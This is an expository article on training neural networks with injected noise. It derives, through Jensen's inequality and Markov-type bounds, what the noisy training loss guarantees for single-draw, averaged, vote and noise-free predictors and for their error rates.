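# Training with injected noise and what it guarantees for noisy predictions

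## Noise in training and noise at prediction time

Noise injection means adding randomness to a neural network while it trains. The noise may shift each input slightly, perturb the signals inside the network, change its weights, or switch off some of its units. Most practitioners inject noise because it tends to reduce errors on new data, and they turn it off when training ends. Others keep it on at prediction time, by choice or because they can't avoid it. Certain energy-saving chips compute with noisy weights, some ensemble methods average over many noisy runs, and one family of defences against tampered inputs relies on the noise for its mathematical proof. For these users, a low training loss under noise seems to be evidence of how well the model will predict under noise. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model predicts and what counts as a guarantee.

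Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, trace training with noisy inputs to 1991. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, trace training with noisy weights to 1994, when it was already intended for analog hardware. Theory lagged behind practice, and Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, still described a justification for the benefit of noise as elusive. The best-known form of noise injection, dropout, switches units off at random. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, reported that it lowered the error on every data set they tried.

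### Classifiers, log-loss and noisy training

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns each possible label a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. It predicts the label with the highest probability. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.105 nats when it is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.605 when it is 0.01. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a loss of 2.303 nats on every example. Log-loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions.

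Training lowers the average log-loss over a set of labelled examples. The program does not compute that average in full at each step. As Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, set out, it estimates the average from a small random batch of examples. With injected noise, a single step goes like this:

1. Pick a batch of labelled examples.
2. Draw the noise, and run the network on the batch with that noise in place.
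3. Compute the log-loss of the noisy outputs.
4. Compute the gradient, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and move the weights a small step the other way.

A *noise draw* is one random sample of all the injected noise. In a network with noise at every layer it is a long list of numbers, and fixing that list turns the model into one particular noisy model. Write $\varepsilon$ for the draw and $p(y \mid x, \varepsilon)$ for the probability that this noisy model gives to the true label $y$ of the input $x$. The quantity that training pushes down is the *noisy training loss*,

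$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, \varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means "average of". The inner average runs over noise draws and the outer one over the training examples.

Each training step uses a random estimate of $J$ that may be too high or too low. Grandvalet and colleagues treat the gap between this randomly perturbed cost and its average as a separate problem. The training loss curve is an even noisier measure of $J$ because the weights change during training. Freezing the weights and averaging the loss over many fresh draws of the noise gives an estimate of $J$ for a finished model.

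Implementations also differ in how often they redraw the noise. Srivastava and colleagues choose a new set of dropped units for every training example. The recipe in *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* redraws one kind of weight noise for each batch and another at every matrix multiplication. Sharing a draw across a batch increases the variance of the estimate of $J$ but does not bias it, since the noise for each example still comes from the right distribution.

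A more serious departure is to stop redrawing the noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies a set-up that makes a fixed number of noisy copies of each input before training starts. A model can fit those particular copies, and its training loss may then be well below its average loss over fresh noise. Joshi and colleagues add noise only in the forward pass and compute the update with clean weights. This is not quite gradient descent on $J$, but it is harmless here because a bound that starts from $J$ depends only on the value of $J$ at the final weights.

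### Where the noise enters

The same definition of $J$ covers noise in quite different places:

- **Input:** add a random number to every pixel or feature, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
- **Activations**, the signals that pass between layers: add noise to each signal, or multiply by it, which Camuto and colleagues rewrite as added noise that grows with the signal.
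- **Weights:** add noise to the stored parameters; Joshi and colleagues scale it to the largest weight in each layer.
- **Dropped units:** multiply each unit's output by a random 0 or 1, so that a network with $n$ such units has $2^n$ possible draws.

Ferianc and colleagues also cover noise injected into the training labels and gradients. This noise affects the trained weights but does not produce a model that is noisy at prediction time, so the argument does not apply to it. Mislabelled examples and other errors already in the data are a separate problem.

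### Four predictors from one set of weights

After training, the same weights can produce predictions in four ways, which can give different results. Suppose that, for one input in a task with two labels, 40% of noise draws give the true label a probability of 0.9 and the other 60% give it 0.4.

The *single-draw predictor* uses one fresh noise draw for each prediction and reports the result. On this input it is right 40% of the time. It is the natural description of a noisy chip. Analog in-memory chips, for example, store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing current through it, which saves energy but distorts the weights. In simulations in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026), device and converter errors cut an image model's accuracy from 84.5% to 37.4%. Training with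 injected noise is a widely used remedy, but Karfakis and Gupta bring accuracy back to 82.9% without retraining, by rearranging the computation before it goes onto the chip.

However, the single-draw description does not fit chips perfectly. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) distinguish programming noise, the error left over from writing the weights to the chip, from read noise, which varies over time. Programming noise is drawn once, when the chip is programmed, and stays the same for every later prediction. The average error over many chips is still the single-draw average, but any one chip's error can be higher or lower.

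Büchel and colleagues tested the language model Phi-3-mini on a set of school mathematics problems under simulated programming noise, using ten random seeds. The off-the-shelf model averaged 58.5%, with a spread of ±8.1 points. After training with injected noise and clipped weights, it averaged 71.4%, with a spread of about ±1 point. The narrower spread may matter as much as the higher average to someone buying a single chip.

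The *averaged predictor* runs the network once for each of many noise draws and averages the class probabilities. In the example, the true label gets $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so the averaged predictor is right every time. It is like a usual ensemble, except that its members share one set of weights instead of coming from separate training runs.

A *vote predictor* also runs many draws, but it returns the label that ranks first in the largest share of them. The true label ranks first in only 40% of draws here, so the vote predictor is always wrong on this input, although it uses the same draws as the averaged predictor. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses votes over noisy copies of an input because the size of the winning share can be used to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the answer. Strictly,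 both the vote and the average are taken over all possible draws. A program approximates them with a finite number of draws, so its answer is still slightly random.

Ordinary dropout uses the *noise-free predictor*, which runs the same weights once with the noise switched off. According to the *Dropout* documentation for PyTorch, a standard software library, the dropout layer zeroes a fresh random selection of signals on every forward call during training and passes its input through unchanged during evaluation. During training, the layer also scales up the surviving signals to keep their average size the same. In the two-label example, the figures 0.9 and 0.4 do not determine the noise-free predictor's output. Training almost never ran the network with the noise off, so its output can be far from the average of the noisy outputs.

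### Jensen's inequality

One piece of mathematics connects $J$ to the averaged predictor. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. Jensen's inequality, which *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) credits to a 1906 paper by Jensen, holds for any convex function $\varphi$ and random quantity $X$ with a finite average:

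$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)] \ge \varphi(\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Because minus the logarithm is convex, the inequality applies when $X$ is the probability of the true label. It then relates the average loss of the noisy models to the loss of their average prediction.

Suppose two noise draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true label. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693 nats, which average to 0.399. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.7, which has a loss of 0.357, lower by 0.043 nats. The loss is lower because the mean loss of 0.399 corresponds to a probability of 0.671, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.5 (the square root of their product), and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean.

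Averaging the predictions over noise draws lowers the loss by the *Jensen gap*, which is the noisy training loss minus the log-loss of the averaged predictor. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when, for every training example, almost all draws give the true label the same probability. It grows as these probabilities spread apart. Two draws with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.68 average to 0.7 and have a gap of only 0.0004 nats. Two draws with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have a mean loss of 2.308 nats, while their mean probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats, so the gap is 1.614 nats.

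The inequality holds wherever the noisy models come from. *JUCAL* (2026) uses it for ensembles of separately trained networks, whose joint log-loss is never worse than the average log-loss of the members. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (Noh, You and colleagues, 2017) applies it to training with injected noise and states it in terms of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the true label. Ordinary noisy training maximises a lower bound on this log-likelihood, and multiplying by $-1$ gives an upper bound on the loss. Noh and colleagues nonetheless predict with the noise switched off, as in standard dropout, and the noise-free predictor appears on neither side of the inequality.

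### Three things a guarantee can mean

If someone claims that a model's low $J$ gives a guarantee for noisy predictions, the claim could be about the training data, new data, or an opponent.

The claim about **training data under random noise** is the modest one, because $J$ is the loss averaged over the training examples and noise draws. It therefore describes the typical noisy loss on those examples, wherever they came from. The claim does assume that noise at prediction time has the same distribution as noise in training. This condition is easy to break. Ferianc and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on one type of image noise surpassed humans on that type but not on others.

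Most users care about predictions on unseen data under random noise. A low $J$ does not guarantee that these are accurate, because a network can memorise its training set despite the noise. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on only 100 or 500 images of handwritten digits, dropout did not help, and they concluded that the network had enough parameters to overfit even with the noise. Dhifallah and Lu show a more extreme case in a simplified model, where each training input comes in a fixed number of noisy copies. As they enlarge the model, its training error on the noisy copies falls to zero at a certain size, and its error on new inputs peaks at that same size. Their test inputs carry no noise, so this comparison changes both the data and the way of predicting. Conclusions about unseen data require either a separate test set or an additional theorem.

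**Stability under a perturbation chosen by an adversary** concerns the worst case, whereas $J$ is an average. Suppose that, for some input, 99% of noise draws give the true label a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 1% give it 0.01. The average loss is only 0.056 nats, but an adversary who could pick the draw would choose from the bad 1% and cause a loss of 4.605 nats. Srivastava and colleagues draw the same distinction between dropout, which minimises the expected loss when units are dropped at random, and some earlier methods, which minimised the loss when an opponent chooses the units to remove.

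With images, the adversary usually alters the input, and can often find a change too small to see that changes the answer of an otherwise accurate classifier. Cohen and colleagues built a vote predictor for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, that is right on about 67% of ordinary test images. They can prove it right on about 49% when an adversary may change each image by a total distance of 0.5, enough to move one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

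## Stating the bound for each way of predicting

The guarantee from training with injected noise depends on how the model predicts. When each prediction uses a single noise draw, training minimises the expected loss itself. When the model averages over the noise, training minimises an upper bound on its loss. Jensen's inequality gives no bound when the model takes a vote across draws, and it gives one for noise-free prediction only in special cases.

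| Predictor | Loss compared with the noisy training loss |
|---|---|
| Single-draw | Equal to $J$ in expectation |
| Averaged probabilities | At most $J$ |
| Averaged logits | At most $J$ |
| Mean prediction, squared error | Noisy squared error minus the variance of the predictions |
| Vote, counting errors | No bound from Jensen's inequality |
| Noise-free | At most $J$ if the logits are linear in zero-mean noise, otherwise no general bound |

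The derivations below take one labelled example at a time. Write

$$J(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[-\ln p(y \mid x,\varepsilon)]$$

for the average noisy loss on the example $(x,y)$, so that $J$ is the mean of $J(x,y)$ over the training set. An inequality that holds for every example also holds for the mean. The noise at prediction time has the same distribution as in training throughout.

### Single draws: an equality

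The single-draw predictor samples a fresh $\varepsilon$ and has loss $-\ln p(y \mid x,\varepsilon)$. The average of this loss over draws is $J(x,y)$ by definition, so no bound is needed. The same equality holds for any other loss, convex or not, as long as training and evaluation use the same one.

The equality describes only the average loss. In the earlier example with draws of 0.9 and 0.5, no single prediction has the expected loss of 0.399 nats. The equality also holds for a chip that reuses one draw for many predictions, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other.

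### Averaged probabilities: at most J

Let $m = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[p(y \mid x,\varepsilon)]$ be the probability that the averaged predictor gives to the true label. The curve $-\ln p$ bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at $m$:

$$-\ln p \;\ge\; -\ln m - \frac{p-m}{m} \quad\text{for every } p>0.$$

Put $p(y \mid x,\varepsilon)$ in place of $p$ and average both sides over the noise. The left side becomes $J(x,y)$. The fraction on the right averages to zero, because $m$ is the mean of $p$. What remains is

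$$-\ln m \;\le\; J(x,y).$$

*Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016) states this inequality for dropout, as an upper bound on loss. The same inequality underlies random self-ensembles, which defend against tampered inputs by averaging noisy runs. The proof does not depend on the network's depth, the kind of noise or the success of training. The bound therefore holds for any weights, though $J$ is large for bad ones.

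A real program averages $K$ draws, not all of them. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, give a short argument that covers this case. Leave out one of the $K$ draws and average the other $K-1$. There are $K$ ways to do this, and the mean of the $K$ results is the average of all $K$ draws. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full average is at most the mean loss of these smaller averages. Since the draws are independent and alike, every smaller average has the same expected loss. Writing $L_K$ for the expected loss with $K$ draws,

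$$-\ln m \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; L_3 \;\le\; L_2 \;\le\; L_1 = J(x,y).$$

With the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the expected loss is 0.399 nats for one draw, 0.378 for two and 0.357 in the limit. The bound therefore holds in expectation for any number of draws. It can still fail on a particular run, such as one where both draws give 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The draws also have to be interchangeable. Mattei and Garreau show that adding a third member that copies the first makes a two-member ensemble worse on average, or at best no better.

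Choosing the model with the lowest $J$ can give a worse averaged predictor, because $J$ is only an upper bound on that predictor's loss. A model that gives the true label a probability of 0.68 on every draw has a $J$ of 0.386 nats, lower than the 0.399 of the model with more variable predictions. But its averaged predictor also has a loss of 0.386, while the more variable model's averaged predictor has a loss of 0.357.

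### Averaged logits: J plus a correction that is never positive

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, $z_c$ for each label $c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Some ensembles average the logits over noise draws, then apply softmax to the averages. This generally gives a different result from averaging the probabilities, so the previous proof doesn't apply directly.

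Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives $z_c = \ln p_c + A$, where $A = \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ is the same for every label. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z_c] = \mathbb{E}[\ln p_c] + \mathbb{E}[A].$$

Adding one number to all the logits does not change the softmax, so $\mathbb{E}[A]$ cancels. The averaged-logit predictor then gives the true label the probability

$$\frac{g_y}{Z}, \qquad g_c = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln p_c]\big), \qquad Z = \sum_c g_c.$$

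Each $g_c$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the noisy models give to label $c$, and dividing by $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Averaging logits is therefore the same as taking the renormalised geometric mean of the probabilities. Its loss is

$$-\ln\frac{g_y}{Z} = -\mathbb{E}[\ln p_y] + \ln Z = J(x,y) + \ln Z.$$

We still need to show that $Z$ is at most 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so $g_c \le \mathbb{E}[p_c]$ for every label. Summing over labels gives $Z \le \mathbb{E}[\sum_c p_c] = 1$. Hence $\ln Z \le 0$, and $J$ bounds this predictor too. *Pushing the Bounds of Dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof, with the result stated as a lower bound on log-likelihood.

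In the running example with two labels, the geometric means are 0.671 for the true label and 0.224 for the other, so $Z$ is 0.894. Averaging logits therefore gives the true label a probability of exactly 0.75 and a loss of $0.399 - 0.112 = 0.288$ nats. This is lower than the 0.357 from averaging probabilities, but the order can reverse, because one draw that gives the true label a probability near zero lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If the two draws give the true label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, then $J$ is 2.649, and the loss is 2.393 from averaging logits and 1.366 from averaging probabilities.

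A quicker proof uses the fact that log-loss is a convex function of the logits. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, uses this proof for two-label problems. The longer derivation also gives the exact size of the gap, $-\ln Z$, and shows that it measures only how much the noisy models disagree and does not depend on which label is true.

*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, describes the same split for ensembles, with the joint loss equal to the mean loss of the members minus a diversity term. Rearranging this gives $J$ as the loss of the averaged-logit predictor plus $-\ln Z$. If two models have the same averaged-logit loss, noisy training favors the one whose draws agree more.

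Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, consider a continuous family of averages and extend the result to those between the geometric and the ordinary mean. The guarantee fails for members of the family outside that range.

### Squared error: the gap is a variance

Models that predict a number usually train on squared error. Let $f(x,\varepsilon)$ be the noisy prediction, $y$ the target and $\bar f = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x,\varepsilon)]$ the mean prediction. Write the error as $(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$ and square it:

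$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2] + 2(\bar f-y)\,\mathbb{E}[f-\bar f] + (\bar f-y)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $\bar f$ is the mean of $f$. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2]}_{\text{noisy squared error}} = \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{loss of the mean prediction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(f)}_{\text{variance of the predictions}}.$$

Suppose the target is 10 and the model predicts 8 or 14 with equal probability. The squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The mean prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1, and the variance is 9. Averaging $K$ independent draws divides only the variance by $K$, so the expected squared error is $1 + 9/K$, or 4 with three draws.

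With squared error, a low noisy training loss therefore guarantees both an accurate mean prediction and a small variance, since neither term can be negative. Using more draws removes the variance but does not change the error of the mean prediction.

Classification has its own squared error, the *Brier score*, which for two labels is the squared distance between 1 and the probability of the true label. By the identity above, averaging probabilities never gives a worse Brier score than the mean over draws, but averaging logits can. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages the logits of repeated forecasts from a language model, notes that the Jensen argument does not cover this case and justifies the method by results instead of proof. For the draws with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, the mean Brier score is 0.615, but averaging the logits gives the true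 label a probability of 0.091 and a score of 0.826, even though it lowers the log-loss. The proof for averaged logits therefore covers only log-loss, and a claim about a different score needs its own proof.

### Votes and error counts: the argument stops

The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose there are two labels, and let $s$ be the share of noise draws that rank the true label first. A single draw is wrong with probability $1-s$. The vote predictor is wrong if $s$ is below one half and right if $s$ is above it. A Jensen-type bound would require the vote's loss to be at most $1-s$, which fails when $0 < s < 1/2$ because the vote's loss is then 1.

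The vote's loss is a step function of $s$, so it is not convex. Voting amplifies whatever most draws already do. A weaker bound on the vote's error still follows from $J$, through the error rate of single draws.

Averaging probabilities has the same problem if the score is the number of errors. Suppose 98% of draws give the true label a probability of 0.505 and 2% give it 0.01. A single draw is wrong 2% of the time. The mean probability is 0.495, so the averaged predictor is always wrong, even though averaging lowers the log-loss from 0.762 to 0.703 nats. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, construct a similar case, in which a model is barely right on most versions of an input and confidently wrong on a few. They give the original model's error as zero, although it is wrong on those few versions. Their conclusion still holds, because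 averaging raises the error rate from a small value to 100%.

This also happens outside constructed examples. Mattei and Garreau trained a small dropout network to tell melanomas from benign skin growths and averaged its predictions over more and more draws, repeating the experiment 500 times. The log-loss fell steadily, but accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear pattern. Accuracy rose on images where the average over all draws is right and fell on images where that average is wrong, which is the expected amplification.

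### The noise-free predictor: covered only in special cases

Switching the noise off is much cheaper than averaging. The bound covers the noise-free predictor if the logits are linear in noise with mean zero. Write

$$z(x,\varepsilon) = a(x) + B(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0,$$

where $a(x)$ is a list of logits and $B(x)$ a matrix. Averaging over the noise gives $\mathbb{E}[z(x,\varepsilon)] = a(x)$, and switching the noise off also gives $z(x,0) = a(x)$. The noise-free predictor is then exactly the averaged-logit predictor, with a loss of $J(x,y) + \ln Z \le J(x,y)$.

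Gaussian noise on the inputs of a classifier with a single linear layer fits this description, as do zero-mean noise on the last layer's weights alone and dropout on the signals entering the last layer. Dropout with the usual rescaling multiplies each signal by a random number with mean 1, and the noise is that number minus 1. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), the paper that introduced dropout, states this result for networks with one hidden layer of $N$ units. The noise-free network's prediction equals the renormalised geometric mean of the predictions of all $2^N$ thinned networks, so its log-loss is lower than their average unless they all agree.

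Once a non-linear layer follows the noise, the proof breaks down. A network with two hidden units is enough to show it. Let a signal of size 1 pass through dropout with a rate of one half. During training the signal $s$ becomes 0 or, after rescaling, 2. With the noise off it stays at 1. The next layer has two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\,s-1), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\,1-s).$$

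Let the logit of the true label be $8(u_1+u_2)-4$ and the logit of the only other label be 0.

| Signal $s$ | When it occurs | Logit of true label | Probability of true label | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | half of noise draws | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 | half of noise draws | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 1 | noise switched off | −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Here $J$ is 0.018 nats. Single draws, averages and votes are right every time, but the noise-free predictor is confidently wrong. The mean of the signal is correct, but the ReLU units respond to the signal's distance from 1, which is never zero in training. $J$ does not depend on the output at $s=1$, so no value of $J$ can constrain that output.

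The example also works with Gaussian noise added to $s$ instead of noise that takes only two values. A few more ReLU units can keep the logit at 4 everywhere except in a narrow interval around $s=1$, which always contains the noise-free signal but almost never the noisy one.

Trained networks need not behave this badly, and a correction term can restore a guarantee. Let $z_0$ be the noise-free logits and $\bar z$ the logits averaged over the noise. The gradient of log-loss with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$, so moving from $\bar z$ to $z_0$ raises the loss by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance between them:

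$$\text{noise-free loss} \;\le\; J(x,y) + \sqrt2\,\lVert z_0-\bar z\rVert.$$

Ma and colleagues call this distance, averaged over inputs, the *inference gap*. Their bound on it depends on how far each layer is from linear, how much its output varies, and the product of the steepest slope of any layer and the mean dropout multiplier. As the network gets deeper, the bound levels off if this product is below 1, grows in proportion to depth if it is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. For a deep network the bound may be far too loose to use, so measuring the gap directly makes more sense. Ma and colleagues also added an estimate of the gap to the training loss as a penalty, and found consistent improvements on three image benchmarks.

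For noise on the weights, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, reach a similar conclusion. Jensen's inequality covers the network at the mean weights if the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of typical neural networks. For smooth losses, they bound the difference between the noise-free loss and the average noisy loss in both directions, using a multiple of $\lVert z_0-\bar z\rVert$ plus a multiple of the variance of the outputs. The upper bound on log-loss above does without the variance term, because convexity in the logits already deals with it. (They call this difference the Jensen gap too, but it compares different predictors and can have either sign.)

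### The same result for data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a model on randomly transformed copies of its inputs, such as rotated photographs, and keeps the labels unchanged. Each random transformation is a noise draw, so the augmented training loss is an instance of $J$. Lyle and colleagues compare it with the loss of *feature averaging*, which averages the model's output over all the transformations. They use Jensen's inequality on each example to prove that, if the loss is convex in that output, feature averaging has a training loss no higher than the augmented one. The proof covers averaged probabilities or averaged logits, depending on what the model outputs. Averaging the features that enter a linear last layer is equivalent to averaging logits, but the proof does not cover averaging at an earlier layer.

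They assume that transforming an input leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as when upright and rotated objects are equally common. A randomly transformed new input then has the same distribution as an untransformed one, so switching off the augmentation and using the plain model gives the same expected loss on new data as the single-draw predictor. Feature averaging cannot increase that loss. The argument fails for Gaussian noise, because adding it to a clean photograph produces a kind of image that clean data does not contain.

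The inequality holds in only one direction, so a low loss for the averaged predictor does not bound the loss of individual predictions. Lyle and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing and averaged its outputs over a few random rotations before computing the loss. During training, the loss of the averaged predictor fell, but the loss on individual rotations rose. Training on the averaged predictor's loss therefore gives up the guarantee for single draws that ordinary noisy training already provides.

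Augmentation also doesn't make predictions consistent across draws on other kinds of data. During training, another network's predictions became more stable for rotated handwritten digits but less stable for rotated clothing. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging at prediction time even for models trained with plain augmentation.

Averaging over every transformation is often impossible. A graph with 20 nodes has about $2\times10^{18}$ equivalent numberings, and a language model may answer differently for each. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, prove that a random set of rewritings can stand in for the full set $G$ if its size grows with $\log|G|$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a set $S$ of random rewritings shrinks the root-mean-square deviation from the full average to at most

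$$\frac83\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{|S|}}$$

times its original size. For the 20-node graph, a guarantee of halving the deviation with 99% probability takes about 1,300 rewritings.

That is many more rewritings than ordinary sampling requires, where the typical deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{|S|}$ whatever the size of $G$, so using four random rewritings instead of one halves it. With the extra rewritings, a single set works for every model and every way of decoding its answers at once. The Jensen bound requires neither number, because it holds in expectation even with one draw.

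Tahmasebi and Weber also prove a counterpart to the dropout example. Two models can respond identically to the original prompt but give different answers when averaged over its rewritings, so no amount of sampling from the original prompt can reveal the averaged answer. In their tests on four language models, whenever a model's answer depended on how the prompt was written, rewriting the prompt was substantially more accurate than resampling it with the same number of runs.

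## Turning the training loss into an error rate

Most users want to know how often a model is wrong, not its log-loss in nats. A low $J$ limits the error rate because every wrong prediction has a log-loss of at least 0.693 nats, but $J$ has to be quite small before the limit is useful. A $J$ of 0.1 nats guarantees an error rate of at most 14.4% for the averaged predictor and at most 28.9% for the vote predictor.

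### Every error costs at least ln 2

If the averaged predictor errs on an input, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the true label. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true label's probability is at most 1/2, and the loss is at least $-\ln\frac12 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

Markov's inequality turns this fact into an error rate. If a quantity is never negative, the fraction of cases in which it reaches a level $c$ is at most its average divided by $c$. With the loss as the quantity and $\ln 2$ as the level,

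$$\text{error rate of the averaged predictor} \;\le\; \frac{\text{its average loss}}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{J}{\ln 2}.$$

The same steps work for one noise draw. Let $e$ be the error rate of the single-draw predictor, averaged over examples and draws. This predictor's average loss is exactly $J$, so $e \le J/\ln 2$. The averaged-logit predictor's average loss is at most $J$, so the same bound holds for its error rate. A vote over draws is wrong only on examples where at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error rate is at most $2e \le 2J/\ln 2$.

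| $J$ (nats) | Single-draw or averaged predictor: error at most | Vote predictor: error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 28.9% |
| 0.35 | 50.5% | 101% (vacuous) |
| 0.7 | 101% (vacuous) | 202% (vacuous) |

These limits apply to the examples over which $J$ is averaged. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on them, $J$ must be no more than 0.0069 nats for the averaged predictor and 0.0035 nats for the vote.

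A model can be far better than chance and still have a vacuous bound. Guessing evenly among ten labels gives a loss of 2.30 nats. A model with a $J$ of 0.7 gives the true label a typical probability of about 0.5, five times the chance level, but the table gives no guarantee about its error rate. This is a limit of $J$ itself, which doesn't depend on how the wrong labels share the remaining probability. Suppose every draw gives the true label a probability of 0.49 on every input, so that $J$ is 0.713 nats. The model is always wrong if the remaining 0.51 all goes to one wrong label, but always right if it is spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

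The constant $\ln 2$ can't be improved either. A model that is certain and correct on 90% of inputs, and gives the true label a probability just under 1/2 on the rest, has a $J$ of about 0.069 and an error rate of 10%, which equals the limit. Most models have error rates below their limit because their correct predictions also add to the loss and many of their mistakes add more than 0.693 nats. For example, if a model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on every draw, the limit is 15.2% but the model makes no errors.

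Anyone who has the model can avoid this slack by counting errors in the noisy runs used to estimate $J$. This gives $e$ directly, and $e$ is never above $J/\ln 2$. The conversion is mainly useful when only the loss is available, as in a published training curve.

### The factor of two for votes

For one labelled example, let $w$ be the share of noise draws that err. The average of $w$ over the examples is $e$. Let $V$ be the error rate of the vote predictor. If the vote errs, the true label has at most half of the votes, so $w$ is at least 1/2 and $2w$ is at least 1. If the vote is right, $2w$ is at least 0. Averaging over the examples gives

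$$V \le 2e.$$

*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of labels and for voters with unequal weights. Its voters are separate models, but each noise draw also turns the network into one particular model, so the result also applies to noisy predictions.

A majority vote can be wrong almost twice as often as a single draw. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the errors fall on a few inputs. If 49% of draws are right everywhere and the other 51% are all wrong on the same tenth of the inputs, a single draw is wrong 5.1% of the time and the vote is wrong 10% of the time. The ratio of the two error rates approaches two as the 51% shrinks towards one half.

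The bound is almost useless in the opposite case. Suppose that 49% of draws are wrong on every input, though not always the same draws. A single draw then has an error rate of 49%. The true label always wins the vote with 51%, so the vote is never wrong, but the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 98%. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, use a case like this to argue that a bound on votes has to account for how the voters' errors combine.

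The exact relation shows what the factor of two leaves out. Let $a$ be the average of $w$ over inputs where the vote is right, and $b$ its average over inputs where the vote is wrong. Then $e = bV + a(1-V)$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{e-a}{b-a}.$$

*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) proves this identity and recovers the factor of two as its worst case, where $a = 0$ and $b = 1/2$. In that case, the draws are unanimous whenever the vote is right and almost evenly split whenever it is wrong.

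The factor is lower for a small number of draws. A vote over an odd number $K$ of draws errs only if at least $(K+1)/2$ of them err, so its expected error rate is at most $2K/(K+1)$ times $e$. This bound is $1.5e$ for three draws and about $1.67e$ for five.

### Counting the errors that two draws share

A sharper bound follows from squaring $w$. If the vote errs, then $w \ge 1/2$ and $4w^2 \ge 1$. For a fixed input, $w^2$ is the chance that two independent draws both err. Let $T$ be this chance averaged over the examples, which Masegosa and colleagues call the expected tandem loss. Then

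$$V \le 4\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[w^2] = 4T.$$

If 10% of draws err on every input, then $e$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 0.01. The new bound, $4T$, is 4%, while $2e$ is 20%. Masegosa and colleagues call these the second-order and first-order bounds.

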